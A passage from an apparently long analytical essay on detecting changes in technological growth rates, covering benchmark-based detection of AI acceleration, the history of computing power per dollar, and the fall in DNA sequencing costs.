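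In practice, the analyst also has to estimate the old growth rate. If it comes from m years of data, the condition becomes 1/n + 1/m ≤ 1/16. With 32 years of earlier data, it takes another 32 years to detect the change. With 16 years or less, the old rate is so uncertain that no amount of later data would be enough.

The wait depends on the ratio of the noise to the rate change, so it varies greatly between technologies. The table uses the simple formula for accumulating shocks, with growth rates and noise levels taken from Farmer and Lafond. Years are rounded up.

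| Technology | Yearly fall in cost (log units) | Yearly noise | Years to detect a doubled rate | Years to detect a rate 50% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1 | 4 |
| Low-density polyethylene | 0.10 | 0.06 | 2 | 6 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 3 | 12 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 9 | 36 |

These noise levels include any real breaks in the data, so the formula may overstate how long it takes to detect a change in some technologies. But that effect is too small to explain the difference between solar modules and transistors. A doubling of the rate is fairly easy to detect in transistors, while solar prices could fall 50% faster for a generation before a simple test could detect the change.

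A jump is much easier to detect than a rate change. With yearly noise of 0.2, a jump of 0.4, or about 50%, reaches two standard errors in its first year. Ordinary noise produces an upward shock that large about once in 40 years, so someone searching a long record should require a larger jump. The fourfold jump in the first section's example would be nearly seven times the noise, so it could be detected without waiting for more data.

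Lists of dramatic events will therefore tend to miss rate changes. Someone can recognize a 50% jump in the year it happens, but a rate change that eventually raises the level fivefold may include no single year that stands out. Finding few rate changes in a list such as AI Impacts' catalogue is little evidence that they are rare.

### Detecting faster AI progress in simulated data

AI progress might be easier to monitor, because developers release many models a year and researchers test each one on many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine the results into a single capability score for each model. They assume that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and they estimate both from the available results. The Epoch Capabilities Index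 (ECI) uses the same method.

To see how soon this method could reveal an acceleration, Ho and colleagues simulated one. Their example has 600 models over about ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a random quarter of them. Capability rises steadily until the start of 2027, at a rate based on the 0.55 units a year they had measured for leading models, and then at least twice as fast. They added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 units, estimated capability scores from the simulated results, and fitted a line with one bend at an unknown date, focusing on the leading models. They counted the acceleration as detected if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one was above a threshold.

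With this amount of noise, detecting a doubled rate took two to three months if all models sped up. Increasing the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, and a quadrupled rate was detected only slightly sooner than a doubled one.

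The three-month estimate is far shorter than the 16-year one mainly because the assumed noise is so small. At 0.55 units a year, a doubled rate would put models 0.14 units above the old trend after three months, nearly three times the noise. The noise is also assumed to be independent from model to model, so errors don't accumulate. That assumption seems optimistic for AI, where a discovery that makes one model better than expected usually carries over to its successors. For the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, the yearly noise is roughly three-quarters of the yearly improvement. If AI capability were similar and its shocks accumulated, detecting a doubled rate would take a little over two years. That is a rough guess, but probably closer to the real delay than three months.

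The larger problem is false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. This is probably because the method compares the slope ratio with a fixed threshold without considering how uncertain the ratio is, and a slope estimated from a few months of data can be far off. If the method never misses a real doubling in the rate of progress and has a 38% false alarm rate, an alarm should raise someone's estimate of the chance of a doubling from 20% to only about 40%.

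Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which then need other evidence. The same caution applies to the April 2024 break that the method finds in their real benchmark data. In its summary, Epoch AI writes that the method can "reliably detect" a doubling within two to three months, but leaves out the false alarms. It does acknowledge that real accelerations may be more gradual than the single sharp bend in the simulation.

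### Common errors

Choosing the break after seeing the data is probably the most common error, and the stricter thresholds only partly correct for it. They account for a search over dates in one series, but not for an analyst who tries several starting years, or who looks at ten measures of progress and reports the one whose growth rate appears to change. With ten independent measures and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false break is about 40%.

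Series that include only record holders are misleading in a different way. A record partly reflects good luck, and the best result tends to be luckier when there are more attempts. If results scatter independently with a standard deviation of 0.2 in log units, the best of 10 attempts will be about 0.31 above the average, and the best of 100 about 0.50. Records in a field that goes from 10 attempts a year to 100 will therefore rise by about an extra 20%, even if typical performance improves no faster than before. This looks like a jump if the number of attempts rises all at once, and like a burst of faster growth if it rises over several years. Record series also leave out years in which nobody beat the existing record, so a steady but noisy trend appears as flat stretches and sudden steps.

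A change in how people measure a technology can also look like a change in the technology. If a statistical agency redefines a product once, the series may jump. If a price index gradually stops capturing improvements in quality, its growth rate will change, as happened with the false slowdown in chip prices. Farmer and Lafond's raw data also don't adjust for the great improvement in television sets or for the added cost of making electricity cleaner and safer. Before looking for a cause, one should check that the same definition applies on both sides of the break.

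Relying on too few points after the break is the hardest error to avoid, because people most want to know about recent changes. The standard search for a break excludes the last 15% of the data, or the last three years of a 20-year series. Andrews later devised a test for breaks near the end of the data, which compares the latest errors with those in every earlier stretch of the same length. If many earlier stretches were just as unusual, there is little reason to think anything has changed. The test avoids some false alarms, but it can't make up for missing data.

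Evidence of a change in growth rate can take years to appear, as it did for American labour productivity (output per worker or per hour). Many economists now think productivity growth sped up around 1995, but one economist with data up to late 1998 still thought it was too early to tell, according to *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* (van Norden, 2010). Estimates of long-run growth changed little until 1999 and then rose sharply in 2000, partly because the official data were revised. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) found significant evidence of a break using monthly data up to April 2001, but the estimated date was around 1994 in some series and 1997 in others.

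More data did not always settle whether growth had slowed. Van Norden describes a model that estimated the probability that American productivity was in a period of slow growth, with results published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In September 2006, the estimate for the first quarter of that year was well under 10%. By December 2008, the estimate for the same quarter was well over 95%, and by March 2010 it was below 60%.

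## When did computing power per dollar speed up and slow down?

Computing power per dollar barely grew in the century before the Second World War. Around 1945 it began doubling every year or two, and its growth rate has changed several times since. The wartime change is clear, but later ones are harder to interpret because chip prices also depend on manufacturers' profit margins and statisticians have to separate price changes from improvements in the chips.

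### Comparing clerks with computers

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) estimated the cost of computing from 1850 to 2006 using data on 253 devices. He measured computing power relative to a person with pencil and paper, who can add two five-digit numbers in about seven seconds and multiply them in 80. For early machines, he mainly compared addition times, because almost all commercial machines before World War II were built only to add. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with an adding machine took a minute and a half to do calculations that took nine minutes by hand.

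Electronic computers need a broader measure. One that Nordhaus uses comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + (word length)/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The numerator is roughly the amount of information in each operation, in bits. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For a person, the denominator is (7 × 7 + 80)/8, or about 16 seconds. A five-digit number is about 16 bits, and Nordhaus puts a person's working memory at 3.3 bits, or one digit. The numerator is also about 16, so a person's computing power is 1.

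For recent computers, Nordhaus uses benchmarks made up of tasks such as compressing data and playing chess. Linking so many different measures could introduce a large error over a trillionfold improvement. As a check, he had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. By Moravec's formula, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion times by the linked index.

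Nordhaus includes interest and depreciation, each at 10% a year, and operating costs in the cost of a machine. He spreads these over 2,000 hours of use a year and adjusts for inflation. From 1850 to 2006, the cost of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of 7 trillion, which is about 43 doublings of computing power per dollar. All but about three of those doublings came after 1945. Relative to wages, the cost fell by a factor of 73 trillion over the whole period.

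| Period | Doublings per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.01 | More than 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 0.65 | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 0.61 | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 0.52 | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 0.31 | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 1.07 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 0.88 | 14 months |

The growth rate of computing power per dollar more than tripled after 1985, and the acceleration is statistically clear. Its date is less certain because Nordhaus set the breakpoints ten years apart instead of estimating them. Splitting the postwar period at 1980 instead gives growth of 0.53 doublings a year before that date and 0.92 after. The industry kept the same basic computer design throughout, so the acceleration did not require a new kind of machine.

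Nordhaus could not explain the slow growth that came before it. A change in the sample may partly explain it. The median machine of the 1980s had half the memory of the median machine of the 1970s, which suggests that the data shifted toward smaller computers.

### Did computing jump during the war?

Nordhaus's best estimate for the wartime break is 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. The published article calls the break a discontinuity, while an earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), called it a substantial acceleration. The regression behind the table can't distinguish a one-time jump from faster growth because it allows only changes in the growth rate. It would treat any jump as part of the faster growth that followed.

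Nordhaus's median figures for each period allow a rough check for a jump around 1945. One can extend the slow trend of the early 20th century forward from about 1920 to 1945, and the postwar trend back from the 1950s to the same year. If the two lines meet, there was no jump.

| Measure | Old trend in 1945 | New trend in 1945 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (person = 1) | 32 | 1,450 | 45-fold |
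| Cost per million units of power (2006 dollars) | $70 | $55 | 1.3-fold |

(Nordhaus's table gives the median cost in the 1950s as $76.40, but the growth rates calculated from it imply $0.76, which is the figure used here.)

On this calculation, computer speed jumped and also began to grow faster. Computing power per dollar also began to grow faster, but with little or no jump. The first electronic computers were far faster than mechanical calculators but also far more expensive, so at first a dollar bought only slightly more computing.

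A 1.3-fold gap is too small to measure with these data. Estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three, and Nordhaus found reasonably reliable prices and performance figures for only 12 technologies from before 1940. Measuring jumps in years of progress can also make a trivial gap look like a large discontinuity when the old trend is almost flat. A 1.3-fold improvement would have taken about 22 years on the old trend, enough to pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but only seven months on the new one.

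The slope ratio is similarly uncertain. Growth was about 75 times as fast after 1945 as before, but the earlier rate is so close to zero that the true ratio could be several times larger or smaller.

### Faster price declines in the 1990s

Jorgenson (2001), in *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, found that semiconductor prices began to fall much faster in 1994, followed by computer prices in 1995. Computer prices changed less because chips made up less than half of a computer's cost. Jorgenson attributed the faster declines to stronger competition, which had shortened the industry's product cycle from three years to two.

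The usual measure of this cycle is the time manufacturers need to make the smallest feature on a chip 30% narrower. That reduction roughly halves the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon. A three-year cycle had been normal since the 1960s, according to the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002). A two-year cycle raises the growth of transistor density from 0.33 to 0.5 doublings a year, a slope ratio of 1.5.

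*Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* (Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, 2008) examines the prices of microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs. Adjusted for quality, these prices fell by 30% a year from 1988 to 1994, 63% a year from 1994 to 2001, and about 40% a year from 2001 to 2004. Performance per dollar therefore doubled 0.51 times a year in the first period, 1.44 times a year in the second, and 0.75 times a year in the third. Its growth rate after 1994 was 2.8 times the earlier rate.

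Aizcorbe and colleagues tested for these breaks with Bai and Perron's method. They used growth rates because they could not rule out that shocks to price levels accumulate over time. For microprocessors, both breaks were significant at the 5% level. Memory prices are noisier, and their second break, in late 2001, was significant only at the 10% level. For semiconductors as a whole, they found only one break, in 1995, also significant at the 10% level.

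A chip can become cheaper because it costs less to make or because the manufacturer accepts a smaller profit. Aizcorbe and colleagues therefore separated the price per transistor into two factors:

price per transistor = (price ÷ cost) × (cost per transistor)

They estimated both from Intel's sales and accounts for microprocessors and Micron's for memory. Any remaining price change reflects quality improvements other than more transistors, or measurement error. The table shows the contributions recalculated from their figures on a logarithmic scale, so that the contributions add up, apart from rounding.

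| Change in price trend | Profit margins | Cost per transistor | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, faster decline after 1995 | 49% | 52% | −1% |
| Microprocessors, faster decline after 1994 | 13% | 6% | 81% |
| Memory, slower decline after 2001 | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Microprocessors, slower decline after 2001 | 34% | 28% | 39% |

Aizcorbe and colleagues attribute most of the faster fall in memory prices to margins, but they subtract annual percentage changes to get that result. On a logarithmic scale, margins and costs mattered about equally. Neither margins nor costs explain much of the acceleration for microprocessors. Intel was also improving its chips in ways that transistor counts don't measure, such as adding cache memory, which stores frequently used data for quick access. Buyers may also have become willing to pay more for speed as the internet spread. Much of the unexplained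 acceleration could therefore be real progress, but the amount can't be measured from these data.

Manufacturing records provide a check that doesn't depend on prices. The narrowest features on chips shrank from 10,000 nanometres in 1969 to 600 in 1993, or about 30% every three years. They then shrank by 30% about every two years, reaching 65 nanometres by 2005. The semiconductor industry's roadmap later put the start of the two-year cycle at 1998, several years after the break in prices. However, neither record shows a slowdown in 2001. Intel's production cost per transistor for its leading chips also fell steadily, by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005.

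Aizcorbe and colleagues conclude that the technology sped up in the 1990s, though by less than price declines did, and that it did not slow down in 2001. The faster price declines were temporary, but the technology was still improving at its faster rate when their data ended. Jorgenson had warned that the faster price declines might not last because they depended on the two-year cycle, but they ended even though that cycle continued.

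Nordhaus's series for whole computers shows no acceleration in 1995. Its growth rate fell slightly, but the difference is not statistically significant. One reason may be that its last period, 1995 to 2006, averages the fast years before 2001 with the slower ones after. Another is that the size of the boom depends on the measure. An index by David Byrne and others, which uses transistor counts, also shows a weaker 1990s boom than the official figures do.

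### Why single processors stopped improving so quickly

Smaller transistors used to bring another benefit besides lower cost. They could switch faster without making the chip hotter, a regularity that engineers call Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to C × V² × f. Here C is its capacitance, the electric charge it must move for each volt, V is the voltage, and f is how often it switches. When engineers made a transistor 30% smaller in each dimension, its capacitance fell by 30%. They could also cut the voltage by 30% and switch the transistor about 1.4 times as often:

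0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7) = 0.49

Each transistor then used half the power and took up half the area. A chip of the same size could hold twice as many transistors and run them 40% faster while producing the same amount of heat.

This stopped working around 2004. At low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are off, so engineers could no longer keep reducing the voltage. If the voltage stays the same, the calculation becomes 0.7 × 1 × (1/0.7) = 1. Each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, so a chip of the same size produces twice as much heat. Manufacturers therefore largely stopped raising clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes each second. They used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip.

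*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 with benchmarks for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in most computers. Improvement slowed around 2005 on benchmarks that measure how quickly a computer finishes one task. It continued at about the old rate until around 2015 on benchmarks that measure how many tasks a computer finishes in a given time, because extra cores can work on separate tasks simultaneously.

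The cost of computing slowed its decline on both kinds of benchmark. The ranges cover separate tests for whole-number and decimal calculations.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost, many tasks | Yearly fall in cost, one task | Average of all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 44–45% | 22–30% | 36% |
| 2005–2015 | 21–22% | 13–17% | 19% |
| 2015–2022 | 9–11% | From a 5% fall to a 15% rise | 3% |

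Coyle and Hampton's growth rate for computing power per dollar in 2000–2005 is equivalent to 0.65 doublings per year, and Nordhaus's rate for 1995–2006 is equivalent to 0.88. The published figures, 19.5% and 60.8%, look like a threefold slowdown because Coyle and Hampton use base-10 logarithms but label them as percentages, while Nordhaus uses natural logarithms.

The dates of the slowdowns are also less certain than they look in the table. Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 because Dennard scaling had ended shortly before, and 2015 to space the breakpoints evenly. The 3% average fall for the last period depends heavily on one test of decimal calculations, in which the cost rose by 15% a year. Without that test, the average is about 9%. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have raised the price of chips that do well on that test, with pandemic shortages adding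 to the effect.

### A slowdown that came partly from the statistics

The American government's producer price index for microprocessors shows a much sharper slowdown, falling by only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. In *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argue that the index missed most of the decline in prices because Intel had changed how it priced its chips.

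The index uses a matched-model method, which compares a chip's price with the same chip's price at an earlier date. Suppose a chip costs $300, and a new one appears at the same price with 1.5 times the performance. If the manufacturer cuts the old chip's price to $200, the index records a 33% fall, which matches the improvement in performance per dollar. If the old chip stays at $300, the index records no fall, although buyers can now get 50% more performance for their money.

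Intel used to cut the prices of older chips. After 2006 it began to leave them roughly unchanged, according to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*. The matched-model index stopped capturing much of the progress from one chip to the next, even though its method and product definition had not changed.

Byrne and colleagues instead used a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on a chip's characteristics and can therefore compare new chips with old ones. Their preferred version fell by 42% a year from 2009 to 2013. That is 0.79 doublings of performance per dollar each year, compared with 0.09 in the official index. Through 2004, by contrast, both indexes fell rapidly and the official one fell faster.

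Correcting the index makes the slowdown much smaller but probably doesn't eliminate it. The corrected price decline of 42% a year is close to the rate for 2001–2004 in Aizcorbe and colleagues' data, but well below their 63% for 1994–2001. Coyle and Hampton found an average decline of only 19% a year for 2005–2015. They may have measured a different part of the market from Byrne and colleagues, who used Intel's posted prices. Coyle and Hampton's benchmarks mostly cover high-end servers, and many of their prices seem to come from Amazon and eBay. Performance per dollar seems to have grown more slowly after the 1990s on either measure, but its growth rate around 2010 could have been anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 doublings a year.

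### Graphics processors and AI chips

GPUs get around the limit on single cores by spreading calculations over many slower ones. Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of computing on GPUs fell by 28% a year from 2006 to 2015 and by 17% a year from 2015 to 2022. Progress in GPUs also slowed, but it was still much faster than in CPUs.

How much the fall in the overall cost of computing slowed depends on how quickly people moved to GPUs. Coyle and Hampton had no data on this, so they tried several assumptions. After 2015, the cost fell by about 4% a year if the GPU share of computing rose from 1% in 2006 to 5% by the end of the period, and by 17% a year if the share rose to 50%.

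In Coyle and Hampton's results, the growth rate of computing per dollar roughly halved after 2005 under every assumption about GPU use. With the highest GPU use, it hardly changed after 2015, so nearly all of the slowdown came before 2015. This contradicts their abstract, where they write that the decline in the cost of computing has slowed since the mid-2010s "but not earlier".

In Britain, the quality-adjusted price of renting Amazon's cloud computers fell fastest around late 2013, when new competition entered the market, and more slowly afterwards. A new competitor can bring prices down once without changing how fast the hardware improves.

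Epoch AI's 2026 estimates imply 1.4-fold yearly growth in compute per dollar for AI chips, or 0.5 doublings a year. This is nearly twice the GPU rate for 2015–2022, but it is weak evidence of an acceleration. Even if costs were known exactly, Epoch's interval for the growth of training compute would allow a rate anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 doublings a year.

The two rates also measure different things. Coyle and Hampton count calculations with 32-bit numbers, while AI developers often train models with shorter numbers, which chips can process faster. Each switch to a shorter format is a one-time gain. Several switches in a row would look like faster growth, but developers can't shorten numbers indefinitely.

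The table lists the main changes in computing power per dollar, with growth in doublings per year.

| Date | Measure | Before | After | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1945 | All computing devices (Nordhaus) | 0.01 | 0.65 | Acceleration, with little or no jump |
| About 1975 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 0.52 | 0.31 | Slowdown, perhaps partly from a change in the sample |
| About 1985 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 0.31 | 1.07 | Acceleration |
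| 1994 | Microprocessors (Aizcorbe and colleagues) | 0.51 | 1.44 | Start of a temporary burst in prices, with a smaller acceleration in technology |
| 2001 | Microprocessors (Aizcorbe and colleagues) | 1.44 | 0.75 | End of the burst in prices, with no slowdown in technology |
| About 2005 | CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 0.65 | 0.30 | Slowdown of uncertain size, exaggerated in official statistics |
| About 2015 | CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 0.30 | 0.05 | Slowdown, smaller if one test is left out |
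| About 2015 | GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 0.47 | 0.27 | Slowdown |

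## Did DNA sequencing costs jump or fall faster?

The cost of reading a human genome fell from $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022. For four years from late 2007, it fell much faster than the cost of computing did in any of the periods above. With another decade of data, those four years look like a temporary burst, though a chart ending in 2011 would have suggested a lasting change in the growth rate. There was also a jump down in 2015.

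### What the cost per genome measures

The figures come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which funded large sequencing centres and collected their costs, usually every three months. The centres read the DNA of many species, and NHGRI worked out what a human genome would have cost at the same rates:

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage

A megabase is a million bases, the letters of DNA, and a human genome has about 3,000 megabases. Coverage is the average number of times the machines read each position. They have to read it several times because reads contain errors and must overlap to be pieced together. In October 2007, a megabase cost $397.09 and NHGRI assumed sixfold coverage, which gives $7.15 million per genome.

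NHGRI's figure for the cost of sequencing a genome is an estimate, not an amount anyone paid. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio, 2026) compares the estimate for October 2005, $13.8 million, with the cost of the dog genome, which is similar in size and was published that year. The whole dog genome project cost about $30 million.

NHGRI's cost figures include labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and the price of each machine, spread evenly over three years. They leave out quality control, the development of new technology, and later analysis to assemble and interpret the sequence. Separate grants, which Schloss describes in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* (2026), funded much of the work on new technology. NHGRI does not adjust the figures for inflation.

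Until about 2004, the centres' reported costs included some spending on technology and software development, which NHGRI later excluded. If the early figures still include that spending, they overstate how fast sequencing became cheaper before 2008.

### From one fragment at a time to millions

Until 2007, the centres used Sanger sequencing. It copies a fragment of DNA many times, with modified bases that stop the copying at random points. This produces copies of every length, each carrying a dye that identifies its last base. An electric field pulls the copies through a thin tube called a capillary, shortest first, and a detector reads the dyes in order. Each capillary read one fragment of 500 to 600 bases at a time, and even a large machine had only about a hundred of them.

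Next-generation machines read millions of DNA fragments at once. In Illumina's version, which soon dominated the market, the fragments stick to a glass surface and the machine copies each one into a small cluster. It then washes dyed bases over the surface, and each cluster takes up one. A camera photographs the surface, and the colour of each cluster shows which base it took. The machine then removes the dye and repeats the process. Each wash and photograph adds a base to every read on the surface, which spreads the cost of the step over millions of reads.

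Short reads, of 75 to 150 bases, are harder to place in a genome than the longer Sanger reads, so NHGRI assumes 30-fold coverage for them. Covering a genome six times with 550-base Sanger reads takes about 33 million reads, while covering it 30 times with 100-base reads takes 900 million. But by NHGRI's figures, the cost per read fell from about 22 cents for a Sanger read in October 2007 to about a thousandth of a cent for a short read four years later.

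In the first drop, between October 2007 and April 2008, NHGRI's estimate of the cost per megabase fell 26-fold, but its estimate of the cost per genome fell only fivefold because of the extra coverage.

The sudden change in January 2008 is partly a result of how NHGRI built the series. Next-generation machines had been available since 2005, according to Stevens's *Dr. Sanger, meet Mr. Moore*, but NHGRI's figures cover only Sanger sequencing up to October 2007 and only the newer machines from January 2008. An average cost across old and new machines would probably have started to fall earlier and changed more gradually. The cost per genome is also for a different product from 2008, because it assumes that scientists can line up the reads against an existing human genome, which takes less coverage than assembling one from scratch.

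### How fast did costs fall?

*Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* (Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, 2026) gives the full cost series. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's table of genome costs has the wrong dates after October 2015. The rates below come from the first and last cost in each period. Each time the cost halves, a dollar buys twice as many genomes, so these rates can be compared with the computing rates in the previous section.

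| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Yearly fall | Halvings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001–October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.15 million | 35% | 0.61 |
| October 2007–October 2011 | $7.15 million | $7,743 | 82% | 2.46 |
| October 2011–May 2022 | $7,743 | $525 | 22% | 0.37 |
| Moore's law line, 2001–2022 | $95.3 million | $78,229 | 29% | 0.50 |

NHGRI's chart includes a line showing what sequencing would have cost if it had followed Moore's law and halved in cost every two years. Actual costs were already slightly below this line before 2008. They then fell almost five times as fast as the line until 2011, and have fallen about three-quarters as fast since. A genome was 1.7 times cheaper than the line in October 2007, 384 times cheaper in October 2011 and 149 times cheaper in May 2022, so the gap has narrowed since 2011.

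October 2011 was chosen by eye as the end of the steep period. Ending that period in April 2012 instead changes its rate to 2.28 halvings a year and the later rate to 0.35, which does not change the argument.

### Jump, rate change or burst?

The three explanations predict different paths for costs after the new machines arrived. If there was only a jump, costs should have gone back to falling at the old rate of 0.61 halvings a year once the centres had switched, which for this test means after October 2008. If the growth rate changed for good, costs should have kept falling at 2.46 halvings a year. If there was a burst, the rate should have returned to 0.61 after October 2011. The lasting rate change and the burst both match the October 2011 figure by construction.

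| Date | Actual cost | Jump | Lasting rate change | Temporary burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | $7,743 | $95,500 | $7,743 | $7,743 |
| April 2015 | $4,211 | $21,500 | $20 | $1,740 |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | $17,400 | $8 | $1,410 |
| May 2022 | $525 | $1,050 | $0.0001 | $86 |

A lasting rate change is clearly wrong, since it predicts that a genome would cost a hundredth of a cent by 2022. A one-time jump predicts a cost within a factor of two of the actual one in 2022, but 12 times too high in 2011. Costs halved 4.4 times in the first year after October 2007, and then 2.3, 1.3 and 1.9 times in the next three years. All of these are well above the old rate, so costs kept falling unusually fast after the first year, though the first year's fall was the steepest.

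The burst fits better in the middle but predicts a 2022 cost that is too low by a factor of six, possibly because the old rate is too high. Between October 2004 and October 2007, after the change in accounting, costs halved only 0.46 times a year. With that as the old rate, the burst predicts about $270 for May 2022, half the actual cost, while the jump predicts $4,600.

It isn't clear that the rate after 2011 was lower than before 2008. The yearly changes were erratic, and if shocks accumulate, the range within two standard errors of their average runs from slightly below zero to almost 0.9 halvings a year, which includes both estimates of the old rate. The last entries are also weak evidence. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's production figures imply that the centres sequenced only about 23 genomes' worth of DNA in each of the last two quarters, compared with 18,000 in a quarter of 2019. Output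 and cost are identical in those two quarters, so the final entry may repeat the one before.

Sequencing costs halved 9.9 times in the four years from 2007 to 2011, which would have taken 16 years at the old rate. That put sequencing 12 years ahead of its trend, enough to pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity if the only data points were from 2007 and 2011. With yearly data, it doesn't pass, because even the first year put sequencing only six years ahead.

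### How the answer depends on the last date

| Series ends | Halvings per year since October 2011 | Natural conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | No data yet | Lasting acceleration, with a slope ratio of 4 |
| April 2015 | 0.25 | Burst followed by a slowdown |
| October 2015 | 0.66 | Burst followed by a return to the old rate |
| May 2022 | 0.37 | Burst followed by the old rate or a slower one |

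In 2011, the rate at which sequencing costs were falling was about to drop by more than four-fifths, but there were good reasons to expect the fast decline to continue. The New York Times, quoted by Koomey in *NY Times.com article yesterday on the deluge of data from DNA sequencing*, reported that the cost of a genome had fallen more than 800-fold in the four years to July 2011, while computing costs would have fallen perhaps fourfold. These figures were right, and four years of quarterly data is more than many studies have after a break in a trend.

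The two 2015 rows differ because the cost of a genome fell by 68% in a single quarter, from $4,211 in April to $1,363 in July. Wetterstrand and LoTempio attribute this drop to the HiSeq X Ten, an Illumina system that ran many machines in parallel with largely unchanged chemistry.

This drop is the clearest jump in the series. Costs fell by 0.25 halvings a year in the three and a half years before it and by 0.20 a year in the seven years after. The drop would have taken six and a half years at the rate just before it, but less than three at the rate before 2008. About two-fifths of the total improvement from 2011 to 2022 came in three months, which a trend line drawn over the whole period hides.

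### Why the fall slowed

The simplest explanation is that a new method leaves a lot of room for improvement at first and less later. Once the centres switched to photographing clusters, engineers could lengthen the reads and fit more clusters on each surface, and the centres could learn to prepare samples more efficiently. These gains kept costs falling after the switch, but each became harder to repeat.

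The production figures offer some support for this. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. The cost per genome fell by about 40% per doubling before October 2007, about 50% during the burst and about 40% afterwards. The later decline was slow per year partly because the centres' cumulative output doubled only every two years, compared with about every five months during the burst. But this is weak evidence about causes, because a centre with a fixed budget produces more when sequencing gets cheaper. The figures also exclude sequencing done without NHGRI's money, which was a growing share of the total.

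Market concentration may also have kept costs up. At the beginning of 2013, NHGRI stopped collecting figures for two rival machines because nearly all production had moved to Illumina's. The centres' costs include what Illumina charges for machines and chemicals, so any increase in its profit margin would appear in the series as slower technical progress, much as Intel's margins affected chip prices. Century of Bio's *What's different* predicted that the end of Illumina's patent protection would let competitors such as the Chinese company BGI bring prices down. The timing suggests that concentration had an effect, but this evidence doesn't separate Illumina's costs from its margins, so the size of the effect is unknown.

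NHGRI's figures include some costs outside the sequencing reaction, such as preparing DNA for the machine, known as making a library. A worked example in *the cost of doing sequencing* (2010) puts a library at $200 and the whole genome at $14,710. A $200 library would have been less than 1% of NHGRI's cost per genome in April 2010 but 38% in 2022. Libraries have probably become cheaper too, but any part of the cost that falls slowly will eventually slow the decline in the total.

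NHGRI's figures exclude the costs of collecting samples, $2,000 each in the same example, and analysing the finished sequence. These costs therefore can't explain why NHGRI's curve flattened, but they do mean that the cost of a whole research project fell less than the curve suggests. Sboner and colleagues (2011) pointed out this problem while the burst was still under way.

### Prices since 2022

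The NHGRI series in Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* still ends in May 2022, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single successor will appear. Companies now use many kinds of sequencing machines, and some produce much longer reads that cost more but reveal more about the genome. Without a newer series, the recent figures are mostly sellers' claims.

| Source | Date | Cost of a genome | Type of figure |
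|---|---|---|---|
| NHGRI | May 2022 | $525 | Estimate from centres' reported costs |
| Illumina | 2024 | As little as $200 | Company claim |
| Complete Genomics | September 2024 | Under $100 | Company claim |
| *Sequencing Costs* | August 2025 | About $270 | Calculated from a typical price, without the library |

The Illumina figure comes from Front Line Genomics. The lowest figure comes from *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024), a page by Complete Genomics, which sells sequencing machines. The last row is the $3 per thousand megabases that *Sequencing Costs* says most of the best machines could achieve, multiplied by the 90,000 megabases in a genome sequenced at 30-fold coverage.

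Adding these prices to the end of NHGRI's curve could make costs appear to fall faster when they didn't. If the cost of a genome fell from $525 in May 2022 to $100 in September 2024, it halved about once a year, five times as fast as in the years after the 2015 jump. If it fell to $270 by August 2025, the rate was only 0.3 halvings a year. NHGRI warns that genome costs from different organisations are not directly comparable, and a company's advertised price may leave out labour, overheads or the machine. Sequencing may have entered another period of faster decline, but we can't tell from these figures.

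## What did new energy sources do to the price of light?

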